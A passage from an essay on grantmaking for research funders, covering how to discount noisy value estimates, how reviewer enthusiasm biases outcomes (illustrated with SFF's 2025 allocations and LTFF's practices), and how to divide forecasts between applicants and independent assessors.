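This correction leaves the order of the estimates unchanged when they are all equally reliable, but it can reverse the order when they aren't. Suppose the detector agenda looks five times as good as a typical agenda, based on careful tests, and the funder keeps 80% of that distance on a log scale. Its corrected value is 3.6 times the typical one. If a more speculative agenda looks ten times as good but rests on a rough guess, and she keeps only 25% of the distance, its corrected value is 1.8 times the typical one. The detector agenda is then the better choice, even though its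 original estimate was half as high.

She can estimate the share to keep by having two reviewers separately value the same set of applications. If their errors are independent and about equally large, the share is the correlation between their estimates on the logarithmic scale. With a correlation of 0.5, she should keep half the distance for a single reviewer's estimate, or two-thirds if she averages the two. But a persuasive application may mislead both reviewers in the same way, which raises the correlation and makes their estimates look more reliable than they are.

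The problem is worse when one enthusiastic reviewer is enough to get a project funded. If twelve reviewers assess a project and each is typically wrong by a factor of three, the most enthusiastic will typically overestimate it by a factor of about six. SFF's process deliberately lets enthusiastic reviewers influence what gets funded. In 2025, its recommenders proposed $1,014,000 for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a research organisation. The three on a track about freedom recommended $1,002,000 of that, and the six on the main track recommended the other $12,000.

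SFF also created a simulated recommender whose curves were the average of everyone's. It recommended nothing for this organisation, perhaps partly because the organisation was already due to receive about a million dollars, but it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI. SFF allocated only $3.58 million through the average, about a tenth of the total, so most of the money was still exposed to individual reviewers' errors.

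### Applicants or independent assessors?

Applicants know their own research best, but wanting the money gives them a reason to exaggerate. Independent assessors have less reason to do so, but may know too little to improve on the applicant's figure. The Long-Term Future Fund tried to solve this by relying largely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. They probably understood the applications better than full-time grantmakers would have, but in a small field such people are also likely to know the applicants or compete with them.

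*Closing the LTFF* gives another reason to keep scores for assessors. The managers didn't want to hand the fund's name to a new team, because the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. If each manager had published scored forecasts, donors could have used those scores to judge the managers in their next roles and to compare them with the new team, starting in its first year.

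It makes sense to divide the estimates between applicants and assessors. The detector group is in the best position to forecast whether its probe will pass a test, and the funder can eventually score that forecast. Assessors are better placed to judge whether anyone else would supply the same safeguard. Someone who has read 40 applications may know that three other teams are proposing a similar probe, and the detector group may have no way to find that out. Assessors should also estimate how much success would reduce the risk, because applicants have the most to gain from exaggerating that estimate and are least likely to be caught. If the same assessors make this estimate for every application, a tendency to go too high or too low will affect all the applications and may not change their ranking much.

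Assessors should still make their own forecast of the test, and write it down before they see the group's, to avoid anchoring on it. If the group says 60% and two assessors independently say 30%, the funder should ask the group what it knows that they don't. It may have an unpublished result that justifies the higher figure. If it can offer only the team's optimism, the funder should use a number much closer to 30%.
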